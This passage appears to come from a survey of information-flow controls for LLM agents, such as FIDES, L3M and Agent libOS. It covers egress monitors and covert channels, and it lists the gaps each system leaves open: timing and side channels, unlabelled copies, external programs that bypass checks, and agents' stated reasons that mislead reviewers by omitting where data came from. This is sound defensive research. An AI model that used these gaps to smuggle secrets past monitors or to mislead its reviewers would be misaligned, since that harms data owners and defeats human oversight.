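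Fixed choices can make messages between agents much smaller. In the L3M extension, the public agent would prepare a menu of options, and the private agent would reply with only the number of its choice. A choice among 256 options carries at most eight bits, however much confidential material the private agent has read. The public agent must understand the options without the private agent's help. L3M enforces neither fixed-width messages nor metered reading, so Eisenach and colleagues have not measured how much work agents could do under either.

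A monitor can also limit the total amount of information that leaves. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes one that marks sensitive values as they enter and looks for them in outgoing data. The monitor also tracks how much information outgoing messages could carry, so even a disguised secret counts against a limit. The paper argues that once a model has processed a secret, label tracking would never catch it in an unknown encoding. That criticism is fair for systems that look for particular values, but less convincing against FIDES or Agent libOS, which label everything a model writes after reading a secret, whatever form it takes.

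### Failures outside the formal model

A proof relies on the labels on the original data, so it does not protect an unlabelled copy of the payroll. The L3M extension would treat any unlabelled outside data as confidential, which is safer but would use up an agent's allowance on harmless files.

The list of sinks can also be incomplete. Zhang requires an operation with several recipients to declare all of them, because approving only the main one would let the others receive the data unchecked. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues present it, checks its policy before tool calls but not before the final reply to the user. Omitting that last check is reasonable if the user may see everything the agent has read. Otherwise, the designer has to add it.

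Trusted code may contain mistakes. L3M's build checker doesn't prove that all the code outside its approved modules is free of side effects. Agent libOS restricts self-written tools, but Zhang describes these restrictions as an extra defence, with no proof that they confine every possible program. LLMbda narrows this gap because its computer-checked proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent.

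Agent libOS checks the destination and the labels when an agent sends code to a shared repository, but a separately approved external program could avoid those checks by running Git directly. Zhang recommends stronger isolation for companies that can't accept this risk.

Labels don't encrypt data, and they can't make a trusted recipient delete it or keep it private. One important recipient is the company that hosts the agent's model. L3M trusts this company, and Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the model's queries and answers, but TACIT hides wrapped data from the company.

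People can carry data past the checks too. Eisenach and colleagues point out that no token controls what the agent writes to its user or what the user then pastes elsewhere. A manager may copy a paragraph from an agent's report into an email without realising that the paragraph contains a salary. The agent's stated reasons for an action can also mislead reviewers by leaving out where a value came from.

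The table gives the main limits that the designers of six systems state, and some of what each system relies on.

| System | Leaks or failures left open | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | Choice and order of tool calls, timing, packet length | The model and the tool descriptions |
| LLMbda, Garby and colleagues | Whether a run finishes | Correct labels on incoming data |
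| TACIT, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | Timing, whether a run finishes, external commands | The Scala compiler, TACIT's library and runtime, the local model |
| Agent libOS, Zhang | Forwarding by recipients, programs that bypass the runtime | The runtime, Python, the operating system, the operator |
| L3M, Eisenach and colleagues | Side channels, secrets copied into permitted files, text shown to the user | Lean, the Linux kernel, the model's provider, the person who grants permissions |
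| *PerMIT* | Timing, whether a run finishes | Storage limits that don't affect the planner |

A system may have a longer list of limits because its designers looked harder, not because it is less secure. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.
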